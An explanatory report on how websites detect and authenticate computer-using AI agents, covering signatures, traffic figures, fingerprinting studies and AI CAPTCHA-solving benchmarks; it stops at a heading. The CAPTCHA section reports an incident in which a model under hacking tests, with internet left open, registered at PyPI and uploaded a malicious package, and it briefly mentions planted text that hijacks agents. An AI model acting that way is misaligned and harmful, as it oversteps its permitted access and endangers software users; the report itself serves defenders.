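# How websites should authenticate and govern access by computer-using AI agents

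## What are computer-using agents, and why do they unsettle website access?

A computer-using agent, or agent for short, is an AI system that carries out a person's task by operating a web browser or a whole computer. It reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms. A chatbot can explain how to return a pair of shoes, but an agent can log in to the shop, find the order and file the return. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser are recent examples. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, at first only in the United States. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by late October more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

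For decades, websites have treated people as customers or readers and automated visitors as bots. Most sites would rather keep bots out, apart from search engines and a few other useful ones. An agent fits neither category because it is a program that a customer sent. A shop that blocks the agent loses the sale, but letting it in means relaxing rules that also stop thieves.

Four parties have a stake in each visit. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a service, such as Meta or OpenAI. The site is the shop, bank or newspaper the agent visits. The fourth party, which many sites use, is a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare whose servers receive each request first, answer it from a stored copy if they can, and filter out what looks hostile. So the CDN's software often decides whether an agent gets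 in, under settings that the site's owner may never have looked at.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. Software around the AI model captures the browser's current state, either as a screenshot or as the page's code, often cut down to a list of buttons, links and text fields. The software sends this to the model with the user's task and a record of the steps so far. The model picks one action, such as clicking a point on the page or typing text into a field. The browser carries out the action, and the software captures the new state. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished, stops without finishing it, or sends the user a question.

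The loop works without the site's cooperation because it uses pages made for people, so agents could start operating across the web all at once. Using these pages also means that everything on them goes into the model, including any text that someone planted to make the agent mistake it for its user's instructions.

Some shopping agents check out through a commerce protocol, an agreed interface that connects them directly to the store's checkout. Others use the store's own pages, as a human shopper would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count of agent purchases kept by a company that screens online orders for fraud, places ChatGPT's and Google's shopping services in the first group and Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent in the second. On Forter's network, agents placed 15% of their orders through stores' own pages in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% in the week of November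 23. Muse probably accounts for most of the increase, since it was barely out in the first of those weeks and placed over half of all agent orders by the second.

### One pair of shoes

Suppose a user tells Muse to buy running shoes in her size, costing at most $120. The agent opens a shop's site, searches, reads several product pages, puts a $112 pair in the cart, fills in her address and card number and presses the button. The shop receives a series of web requests of the same kind that any browser sends, and they carry these things:

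- an IP address, the number of the network connection from which the request came;
- a user-agent string, a line of text in which the browser gives its name and version (the term is decades older than AI agents and has nothing to do with them);
- cookies, small pieces of data that the shop stored in this browser earlier and that the browser now returns;
- perhaps a login, if the agent has signed in to the user's account with the shop.

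The list does not include her instruction, so only she and the operator know about the $120 limit. If the agent misread a price and bought a $140 pair, the shop would see an order with a working card and a correct address, and no sign of a mistake. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem that servers deal with intermediaries and cannot see the users behind them.

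How much the four signals reveal depends on the kind of visitor. A crawler is a program that fetches many pages for its owner, for instance to index them for a search engine or to collect training data for a model. The large AI companies give their crawlers names. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separate ones for training, for search and for looking up pages when a user asks a question (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*), so a site can admit one and refuse another. Those controls do not affect an agent that arrives in a regular browser without such a name.

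A hosted agent runs on the operator's servers. Muse, for example, works in a browser inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. In the security company DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and CDN infrastructure. The agent's user-agent string is little help in identifying it, because Muse appears on networks as a Chrome browser, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. The shop therefore sees what looks like an ordinary browser connecting from a data centre, where few people browse.

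A local agent runs in a browser or program on the user's own machine, as Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome do. Its requests come from the user's home connection and carry her cookies, often for an account she is already signed in to. The shop cannot tell the agent from its user by the four signals alone. Amazon took Perplexity to court over Comet's shopping in Amazon customers' accounts.

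| What the site receives | Crawler | Hosted agent | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | A data centre's | A data centre's | The user's home, office or phone connection |
| User-agent string | Usually the crawler's own name | Often an ordinary browser's | An ordinary browser's |
| Cookies | Usually none | None at first, or those from the agent's earlier visits | The user's own |
| Login | Usually none | Only if the user has supplied one | Often already active |

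### Claiming, proving and permitting

People discussing agents tend to confuse three things that security engineers distinguish. Identification is saying who one is, without proof, authentication is proving that claimed identity, and authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do.

A user-agent string identifies a program without proving its identity, because it is free text that any program can copy (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026). HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of the requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. Attackers use these names because sites have let the real bots past their defences. An IP address is harder to fake but is also weak evidence, because cloud providers share addresses among customers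 and reassign them, and lists of trusted addresses soon go out of date.

When the agent types the user's password into the shoe shop's website, the shop authenticates her account and then authorizes whatever that account may do, including seeing past orders, changing the delivery address, and paying with the stored card. The shop has authenticated neither the agent nor its operator. The user gave the agent permission only to buy one pair of shoes for at most $120. This kind of limited permission from a user to an agent is called delegation, and an ordinary login does not include it.

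The operator, at least, can prove its identity with a digital signature. It creates two mathematically linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own web domain. To sign a request, the operator's software puts the private key and chosen parts of the request into a formula that produces a short code, the signature, which it sends with the request. The site checks the signature by putting it, the public key and the same parts of the request into a second formula. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and nobody has altered the signed parts since. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but it is of no practical use for producing one.

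If the signature matches the public key on OpenAI's domain, the shop knows that someone with OpenAI's private key signed the request. Normally that means OpenAI's system sent it, but a thief with a copy of the key could also produce a valid signature. The signature doesn't show whether a user exists, what she asked for, or whether the agent will behave. It authenticates the operator, but the site must still decide for itself what the agent is allowed to do.

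Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, applies this technique to automated visitors, but most agents do not use it yet. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around October 12, 2026, without announcing it, but few of Muse's requests carried a signature at the end of that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Lagonsin reports that Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection to banks and other large sites, examined agent sessions on its customers' sites from July to September and found that 97.7% of those it judged legitimate disclosed no verified identity.

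### How much traffic agents make up

Almost every figure on this subject comes from a company that sells bot controls and measures its own customers' sites. These figures are biased upward, both because the company has a product to sell and because its customers often signed up to deal with a bot problem.

Cloudflare's traffic figures are the most quoted. In June 2026 it counted 57.5% of requests as automated and 42.5% as human, according to *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026). At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put the automated share above half. Cloudflare counts requests for web pages, so a crawler that fetches ten thousand pages is counted ten thousand times.

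Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted visitors instead. His detection service recorded 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November, and 44% of them were bots. The service registers only clients that run JavaScript, the small programs inside modern pages, so it misses many simple crawlers. When he restricted Cloudflare's data to requests for JSON, a format that JavaScript programs use to fetch data, the bot share fell to 39%. The two sources are therefore closer than their headline figures. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, reports a lower bot share than either, at 35% of visits.

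Agents account for very little of this traffic. Packer found that they made up 0.2% of visitors, or about one in 300 excluding bots. His service is two months old and has a few dozen customers, so the sample is small. But he sells agent detection, so he has nothing to gain from reporting a low figure.

The true share may well be higher. Fortune (2026) noted in July that bot detection counts only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. A good local agent does neither, so it is counted as a person.

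Using the term "agent" loosely also leads to overcounting. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests of "AI agent traffic" in the third quarter of 2026, but according to Pogorelec's breakdown, two Meta crawlers made about half of them. Agents as defined here made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 0.25% of the quarterly total.

Agent traffic is growing very fast, though. DataDome's figure of 58.2 million is up from 12.5 million in August. Rijo reports that on the sites HUMAN Security protects, agent requests in October were 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's. Muse sent 59% of the October requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. DataDome had put Muse at 33% of September's agent requests, although it detected Muse only in the last nine days of that month. Muse also leads in purchases, with 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week to November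 29. Over the Black Friday weekend, agent orders on that network were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, mainly because there were so few in 2025. Packer compares projecting from such curves to extrapolating from a newborn's first months of growth, which would greatly overestimate the child's height as a toddler.

### What sites fear and what users want

The first problem is fraud detection. A visitor that moves quickly through product pages and checks out within a minute may be someone's shopping assistant or a criminal testing stolen cards, and HUMAN Security acknowledges that both behave the same way. Arkose Labs found that 96.8% of sessions by the agent Instinct looked like medium or high risk because it uses techniques common among attackers, yet Arkose linked none of them to an attack. A shop that blocked sessions with those risk ratings would have turned away almost all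 of Instinct's users and stopped no fraud.

The second worry is the load that agents put on websites. DataDome's customers found that traffic grew more that quarter than they had planned capacity for, but crawlers caused most of the growth. An agent buying one pair of shoes perhaps opens as many pages as its user would have.

Advertising is a more serious loss. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* describes how agents disrupt advertising models and visitor statistics that assume a human reader. Advertisers don't want to pay for a banner that only a model has processed, and a shop can't tempt an agent into impulse purchases the way it tempts a person.

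Agents also make disputed orders harder to resolve. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the user can truthfully say that she never chose them, even though the order came from her account and was charged to her card. The operator, whose model made the mistake, was not a party to the sale. The average agent order on Forter's network this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, so the money at stake is not trivial.

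Users mostly want agents to search and browse for products. In October, 85% of agent requests on HUMAN Security's network went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. A study by Microsoft's analytics service Clarity, discussed by Packer, found that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. This figure is higher partly because it counts sessions, and a single session can make dozens of requests before reaching one payment page. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

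Many sites have so far responded by blocking agents. In May 2026, agent traffic on HUMAN Security's network fell by 4.3%, while the share that sites blocked kept rising, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* (2026). Forter advises shops against blanket challenges such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, because they drive away paying customers on the busiest days of the year. It recommends judging the identity and intent behind each order instead, a service it sells.

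## How do websites detect automated visitors?

Bot detection means inferring from a visitor's traffic and behaviour that a program is in control. Unlike a CAPTCHA, it requires no action from the visitor, who usually doesn't know it is happening. Since the 1990s, sites have added new signals as bot makers found ways around the old ones. They rarely dropped any, so most large sites now use several at once.

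### Signals from the connection

Early web servers logged each request's time, IP address and user-agent string, which names the visitor's software. A site owner who found a crawler's name in the log could block its requests. This worked as long as programs gave their real names, but now the string identifies only bots whose operators are honest or careless. An agent that drives Chrome sends Chrome's usual user-agent string without having to fake it.

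Reputation services list IP addresses that have sent spam or attacks and those that belong to data centres, and sites treat traffic from both with suspicion. This assumes that an address will keep behaving as it has before. That assumption became less reliable as many people came to share single addresses and some automated traffic moved to home connections. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent 12 tools, six of them agents, to decoy websites. Two of the hosted agents each connected through more than 30 networks, and a reputation service marked at most 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres. Cloudflare's free bot filter also admitted simple download programs that openly gave their names, probably because the requests came from university addresses with a good reputation.

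Sites also measure how fast requests arrive. A crawler can fetch dozens of pages in the time a person takes to read one, so a limit on requests per minute stops the crudest crawlers. A crawler that runs slowly or spreads its requests across many addresses stays below the limit, while an office where a thousand people share one address may exceed it. AI agents are also slow, because the model needs seconds to choose each step. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared 720 visits to a test shop by people, scripted bots and agents. From first request to last, the median bot visit took 4 seconds, the median human visit 39 and the median agent visit 44.

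A fingerprint is a set of technical details that together point to a particular program or device. One kind comes from the message a browser sends to open an encrypted connection. The message lists the encryption methods and options the browser supports, and this list differs between programs. Sites condense the list into a short code. CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that sites compare fingerprints with those of known bots. If the user-agent string names Chrome but the code matches that of a simple download tool, the visitor is almost certainly automated.

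The older format for these codes, JA3, stopped giving stable results when Chrome began to shuffle part of its list, so its successor, JA4, sorts the list first. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this history and a more basic limit, that many programs share the same code. An agent in an ordinary browser has that browser's code. Xu and Li found the same codes on people's Chrome browsers and on several of the bots and agents in their study.

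### Signals from the browser and the hand

The other kind of fingerprint comes from the browser. A script in the page reads the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other properties. Peter Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010) drew attention to such fingerprints as a way of tracking people without cookies. Bot detectors look for combinations that real devices rarely have, and for signs that software is controlling the browser. These checks became less effective once bots ran in full browsers on normal computers. They still work against many hosted agents, because an operator tends to run thousands of identical virtual machines. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always reported a 1280 × 960 screen to Fayolle's decoy sites, and no other tool did.

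Page scripts can also record the path of the mouse, the rhythm of scrolling and how long each key stays down. People move irregularly, so detectors treat movement that is too regular or missing as a sign of a program. By 2013, Zi Chu and colleagues were using such measurements to find bots that posted on blogs. Software has since become better at imitating human movement, and the measurements take time to collect. Mouse data is also unavailable for the many people who browse on phones.

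Detection services now combine these signals into a risk score. Xu and Li describe Cloudflare's score as an estimate of how likely a request is to be automated, based on known fingerprints, checks that run in the browser and machine-learning models. The site then sets a cut-off and decides how to handle requests beyond it, for example by blocking them, delaying them or requiring a CAPTCHA. It can be strict at the login page and lenient on product pages. Combining signals can reveal contradictions between them, but it adds little when every signal comes from a real browser. In July 2026, Cloudflare responded with Precursor, which monitors a visitor's whole session instead of making a single check, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*.

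### Why local agents are the hardest to detect

Almost everything a detector would measure about a local agent is also true of its user. In Fayolle's study, local agents shared the good reputation of the user's network and often had the same connection code as a person using the same browser.

Browser fingerprints are also of limited help. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran several local agents on one Mac. Three, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude extension and the open-source Browser Use, produced identical fingerprints because the fingerprinting script was reading the properties of the Mac. No human participant shared a fingerprint with an agent, but only because the participants used their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn against expecting the same in practice. A customer who shops by hand one day and sends the Claude extension from the same computer the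 next would probably leave the same fingerprint both times.

Websites can also use behaviour to detect automated visitors, but behaviour can change partway through a visit. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe sessions in which a person browses a store and then hands the checkout to an assistant. Labelling the whole session "human" or "bot" would be wrong for part of it.

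### How well do fingerprints identify agents?

In 2026, several research groups tested whether websites can detect agents. Each built a website that recorded detailed data about its visitors, sent agents and people to it, and trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) to identify the visitor. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,383 visits by agents, older automation tools and people. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel, and had 30 people do the same tasks. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum, and recorded 1,000 sessions per agent and 546 student sessions in total.

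The table shows how often each classifier was right. The figures for Wang's study are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a classifier misses a visitor or gives that visitor's label to another.

| Signals available to the classifier | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 60% | – | – |
| Encrypted connection | 45% | 77% | – |
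| Request headers | – | 82% | – |
| Request timing | – | 86% | – |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% | – | 0.82 |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 100% | 0.999 |
| All signals tested | 99% | 100% | 1.00 |

Behaviour distinguishes agents from people so well because current agents do little to imitate human movement. In Wang's study, every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target instead of travelling across the screen as people's pointers did. Several agents entered whole passages at once, and those that typed key by key did so far faster and more evenly than any student. Some agents come with settings meant to hide automation, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these often made the agents easier to recognise because the details they changed contradicted others.

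Near-perfect laboratory scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a real site, mainly because the human samples are small and uniform. Fayolle's human visits all came from two of the research team's computers. Kang's 30 participants all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the network signals that seemed to identify a human may have partly identified that laptop instead. Wang's students used their own machines, but the final test included only about 110 of their sessions. A classifier that makes no mistakes in 110 sessions could still have a true error rate of almost 3%.

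Detectors that sort visitors only into humans and bots do much worse with AI agents than detectors with a third category for agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to tell people from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by Claude. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors recognised every agent session. The case for a third category is good, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because Claude was the only agent and the bots were simulated. The human recordings also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas Claude filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell those tasks apart.

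A site also needs to recognise agents released after it trained its detector, but these studies do not test that because they all trained and tested on the same agents. Some tested unfamiliar tasks, with mixed results. Xu and Li's classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on a shopping task they had not been trained on, and all their mistakes confused bots with agents. In Wang's study, the behavioural classifier's score fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a new task, although adding browser fingerprints raised it above 0.93.

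The closest evidence on new agents comes from *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), which tackles the harder problem of identifying which AI model is driving an agent. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon. When the classifier had seen all 14 in training, its F1 reached 0.96 for the most recognisable model. The researchers then left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could tell that the missing model was unfamiliar, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6 and the best reached 0.84, but one scored 0.38, worse than guessing. Recognition also dropped almost to chance when the same models ran inside different agent software, until the researchers retrained the classifier on both kinds. Telling agents from people may well carry over better, since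 all of Wang's agents shared the jumping pointer. But a detector that depends on such habits could stop working after a software update, so a site would have to keep collecting new examples.

### The base-rate problem

A detector that rarely flags innocent visitors can still produce many false alarms, because most visitors are innocent. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5% are abusive, and its detector catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would catch 47,500 abusive requests and wrongly flag 19,000 others.

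- Of the 50,000 abusive requests, it flags 47,500.
- Of the 950,000 innocent requests, it flags 19,000.
- It therefore flags 66,500 requests, and 19,000 of them, or 29%, are innocent.

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common abuse is (the base rate). Suppose a detector flags 95% of abusive requests and 2% of innocent ones. If 1% of a site's requests are abusive, then out of a million requests it would flag 9,500 abusive ones and 19,800 innocent ones, so 68% of its flags would be wrong. Even on a site where 5% of requests are abusive, the detector would have to flag only about 0.26% of innocent requests, instead of 2%, to reduce the share of wrong flags to 5%. A stricter cut-off can achieve that, but it lets more abuse through.

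Agents are even rarer, at about 0.2% of visitors in Packer's count, or 2,000 in a million. A detector that recognised 99% of agents and mistook only 1% of other visitors for agents would flag 1,980 agents and 9,980 others, so 83% of the visitors it flagged would not be agents. This problem is not apparent in the laboratory studies because agents make up a much larger share of their data. Wang and colleagues recorded about 13 agent sessions for every human one.

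The errors do not fall evenly on everyone. They tend to fall on people whose equipment or habits differ from those of the typical visitor:

- People who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through its own servers, share an address with many strangers, often in a data centre. One abusive subscriber can spoil the address's reputation for the rest.
- Privacy browsers withhold or standardise the properties that make up a fingerprint, so their users can resemble a bot that is hiding something.
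- Blind people who use a screen reader, which speaks the page aloud, often navigate by keyboard and produce no mouse movement. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, as several of Wang's agents did.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists reasons why human patterns online have changed, including screen readers and company networks that route employees' traffic through a shared proxy.

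Because the causes persist, a site flags the same people repeatedly. Suppose that half of the 19,000 wrongly flagged requests in the example come from a group that makes 3% of the innocent requests. The site would then flag one in three of that group's innocent requests, but rarely flag anyone else's. A person in the group may face a puzzle at every login or have an order fail without explanation. If she gives up, the site may count her as a bot it stopped, so the mistake will not show up in its records.

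### From "human or bot?" to "wanted or unwanted?"

For a long time, websites checked whether a visitor was human because the answer was a good guide to whether they wanted the visit. Lee and Elmore point out that the old rule of thumb that bots are bad and humans are good has exceptions, because humans can be fraudulent and bots can be helpful. AI agents make the rule even less reliable, since many of them are doing what a paying customer asked.

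A site can instead judge visits by whether it wants them, and set different rules for different pages and actions. It might let any agent read product pages, require more evidence before a purchase, and block any visitor, human or automated, that tries one stolen card after another. An agent's fingerprint helps only partly with this, because it identifies the software but not the user's purpose. A ticket seller may want to allow an agent that buys two seats for a family and stop one that buys two hundred for resale, but both could be the same product with the same fingerprint.

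## Do CAPTCHAs still keep AI agents out?

For more than twenty years, sites that can't tell whether a visitor is human have usually asked for proof with a CAPTCHA. These puzzles still stop agents fairly often, but the best agents now solve most puzzles of the familiar kinds, and the ones that reliably defeat them are research designs.

### From warped letters to invisible scores

Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the idea in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A program sets and marks the test, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a person judges whether the other party is human. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed building each test on a problem that AI researchers had not yet solved, such as reading warped letters. The test would separate people from programs until somebody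 broke it, and breaking it would mean progress in AI. This argument doesn't guarantee that, once a test is broken, another problem that is easy for people and hard for machines will be available.

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic, meaning that the task should be easy for a person and expensive to do with software. This is a weaker standard than von Ahn's, which a puzzle fails if programs can solve it. Such a puzzle may still meet Rijo's standard if solving it costs an attacker more than the abuse would earn.

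By 2003, researchers had written programs that could read the warped text in CAPTCHAs. Sites warped the text further, which also made it harder for people to read. They later adopted image grids, with instructions such as "select all squares with traffic lights", and then small logic games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons. In 2014 Google introduced a version with a checkbox that showed a puzzle only to visitors who looked suspicious. Its 2018 version dropped the puzzle and scored each visit on the visitor's behaviour, which made it a form of bot detection with the same weaknesses as other forms.

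By 2023, programs had caught up with people at solving CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) compared the results of 1,400 people, who solved 14,000 puzzles, with those of published attacks. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and bots took less than a second. People were right 50% to 84% of the time and bots 99.8%, so a wrong answer was better evidence of a person than a right one. On Google's image grids, people were right 81% of the time and bots 85%. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner et al., 2024) then described an attack that got past those grids every time, compared with about 70% for earlier attacks. It also found that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history as well as puzzle answers.

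### What general-purpose models can solve

Each of those bots handled one kind of puzzle. A general AI model can read the instructions, look at the picture and try puzzles it wasn't built for. In 2025 several groups tested such models on many kinds of puzzle. Luo and colleagues' *Open CaptchaWorld* put 225 puzzles of 20 types on web pages for people and agents to solve. Teoh and colleagues' solver, Halligan, which is based on a model that takes in both images and text, passed 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles. For *Reasoning Under Vision*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,839 puzzles of seven types from real websites. Commercial models averaged about 22% when they had to answer immediately, but the researchers' solver, which let such models reason first, averaged 83.9% over the seven types.

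*COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model versions on static images of 18 CAPTCHA types, mostly to find out which types still worked. On average, the models passed 11 types more than 40% of the time and six types less than 20% of the time. They were good at recognising things but poor at exact positions, order and counting.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, estimated how often visitors encounter each type of CAPTCHA. They sent an agent to the login and registration pages of 10,000 well-connected sites, found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of the sites, and weighted each type by the estimated traffic of the sites that used it. Two kinds of image grid account for 71% of the weighted total, and warped text for another 17%. The study appeared in July 2026, but its models date from 2025.

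Scores on the older puzzles have risen a lot since then. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of one *Open CaptchaWorld* type, and that leading models passed 80% to 90% of another. In response, it introduces 27 new types. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 4,000 fresh puzzles of the 20 old types, so that models could not have seen the answers. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces puzzles made of moving dots.

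Two further tests also looked at how an agent reached its answer. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., June 2026) tested eight models on ten puzzle types. It first marked only the answers, then also checked the action trace, which records the clicks, drags and timing behind each answer. In October, largely the same group repeated the trace check with newer models in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng et al., 2026).

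| Test | Puzzles | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, *Open CaptchaWorld* | 225 of 20 types | 93.3% | o3, 40.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, *MirrorCAPTCHA* | 1,000 of 18 types, weighted by frequency | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, *COGNITION* | Still images of 18 types | – | GPT-5, 60.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | 519 of 27 new types | 98.8% | GPT-5.2, 5.9% |
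| Song and colleagues, June, answers only | 10 types | – | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% |
| Song and colleagues, June, trace checked | 8 of those types | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CaptchaArena* | 4,000 of 20 types | 94.1% | Best of three commercial models, 69.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, moving dots | 600 | 99.6% | 16.8% |
| Song and colleagues, October, trace checked | 9 types | – | GPT-5.5, 66.7% or 80.0% depending on the agent software |

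Nobody seems to have published solve rates for the newest models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so current agents may do better than those in the table. The only evidence for a stronger model is a single incident. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to register at PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a test of its hacking skills in which the testers had left an internet connection open. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages were taken up by the site's CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same pictures, unable to pick out the odd shape, until the puzzle expired. The model eventually uploaded a malicious package, so the CAPTCHA only delayed it.

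### Why the results disagree

Much of the gap between the scores of 5.9% and 90% comes from the choice of puzzles. Liu and colleagues kept a new puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of a trial batch and people passed more than 90%. A low score for Gemini 3 Flash was therefore built in, and low scores for similar models were likely. The result shows that people can still easily solve puzzles that defeat these models, but it doesn't measure how well the models solve the puzzles on an ordinary login page.

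The moving-dot puzzles also target a known weakness. Each shows a word, an object or a human action made of dots that drift against a background of other drifting dots, so a single frame reveals almost nothing. The best agent scored 16.8%, about what guessing among the six answers would produce. Most of the difficulty disappeared when the researchers removed the background dots, so the agents were not simply failing to operate the page. But the researchers assumed an attacker would use a general-purpose agent, and a program written for this one puzzle might do much better.

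The history of image grids is a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 64% of the nine-picture grids but only 15% of the grids that cut one picture into sixteen squares. Plesner's specialised program had beaten Google's grids a year earlier. Training can also close such gaps at low cost. In *CaptchaArena*, a small open model improved from 11.4% to 71.7% after training on puzzles of the same types, passing the three commercial models. A site worried about attackers should therefore look at the best solver of any kind, while a site that wants to know whether its customers' assistants get stuck should look at general-purpose agents.

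An agent's solve rate also depends on the software around the model. Some agent programs treat a picture as a single object and can't click on a point inside it, so in *MirrorCAPTCHA* every agent of that kind scored zero on the same six types, regardless of what its model could see. In the October test, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42% of the puzzles when run in one existing agent program and 77% in the researchers' own. New software can therefore raise a solve rate quickly, even if the model stays the same.

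On the eight CAPTCHA types where the June test could check the trace of an agent's actions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88% of the time but passed only 24% of the time once its actions also had to look plausible. The drop suggested that behaviour was a stronger barrier than the puzzle, but that barrier may not last. Four months later, GPT-5.5 passed 67% of a similar set using existing software, though the setups differ somewhat. It is unclear how many people would fail the trace check, because the June paper's main results include no human score.

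### Retries and the price of a pass

All these figures are for a single attempt at a puzzle, but most sites let a visitor who fails try another. If a solver passes each puzzle with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With three attempts, a solver with a 60% pass rate gets through with probability 1 − 0.4^3 = 93.6%, which is about the human score on a single puzzle.

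The assumption that tries are independent matters because a 60% average could also come from a solver that always passes six out of ten puzzle types and never passes the other four. If the site keeps showing the solver the same type, three tries help it no more than one. *COGNITION* therefore reports three-try rates for each puzzle type, though Wang and colleagues calculated most of them from single tries.

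The attacker's cost also depends on the pass rate. If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then on average a pass takes 1/*p* tries and costs *c*/*p*. At 3 cents a try, that is 5 cents with a 60% pass rate and 60 cents with a 5% pass rate. Limiting each session to *k* tries doesn't change this average. A session then uses (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/*p* tries on average and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the attacker still needs 1/*p* tries per pass. The attacker has to open more sessions, which gives the site more chances to notice, but pays the same for solving.

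*COGNITION* put the cost of a pass at under 10 cents for the CAPTCHA types that GPT-5 handled well, and 10 to 100 times more for the hardest. Liu and colleagues report a much higher cost for GPT-5.2, which passed 5.9% of their puzzles for a total of $3,122. Its scores on individual types come in steps of 20 points, which suggests that it took the short version of the test, with five puzzles per type. If so, it passed eight of 135 puzzles, at about $390 each. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest model in their results, passed 3.2% for a total of $6.50, or about 40 cents a pass if it took all 519 puzzles. That casts doubt on their conclusion that attacking the puzzles would be financially ruinous.

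Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for less. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that human solving services charge half a cent to two cents per puzzle and are 80% to 90% accurate. At one cent per puzzle and 85% accuracy, each successful solve costs about 1.2 cents. Since people have to be able to solve any CAPTCHA, an attacker can get past even one that no machine can solve for little more than these workers charge. Software may become cheaper than that. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, cites research on a solver that improves with use, so an attack could become cheaper as it goes on.

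### What a pass still shows

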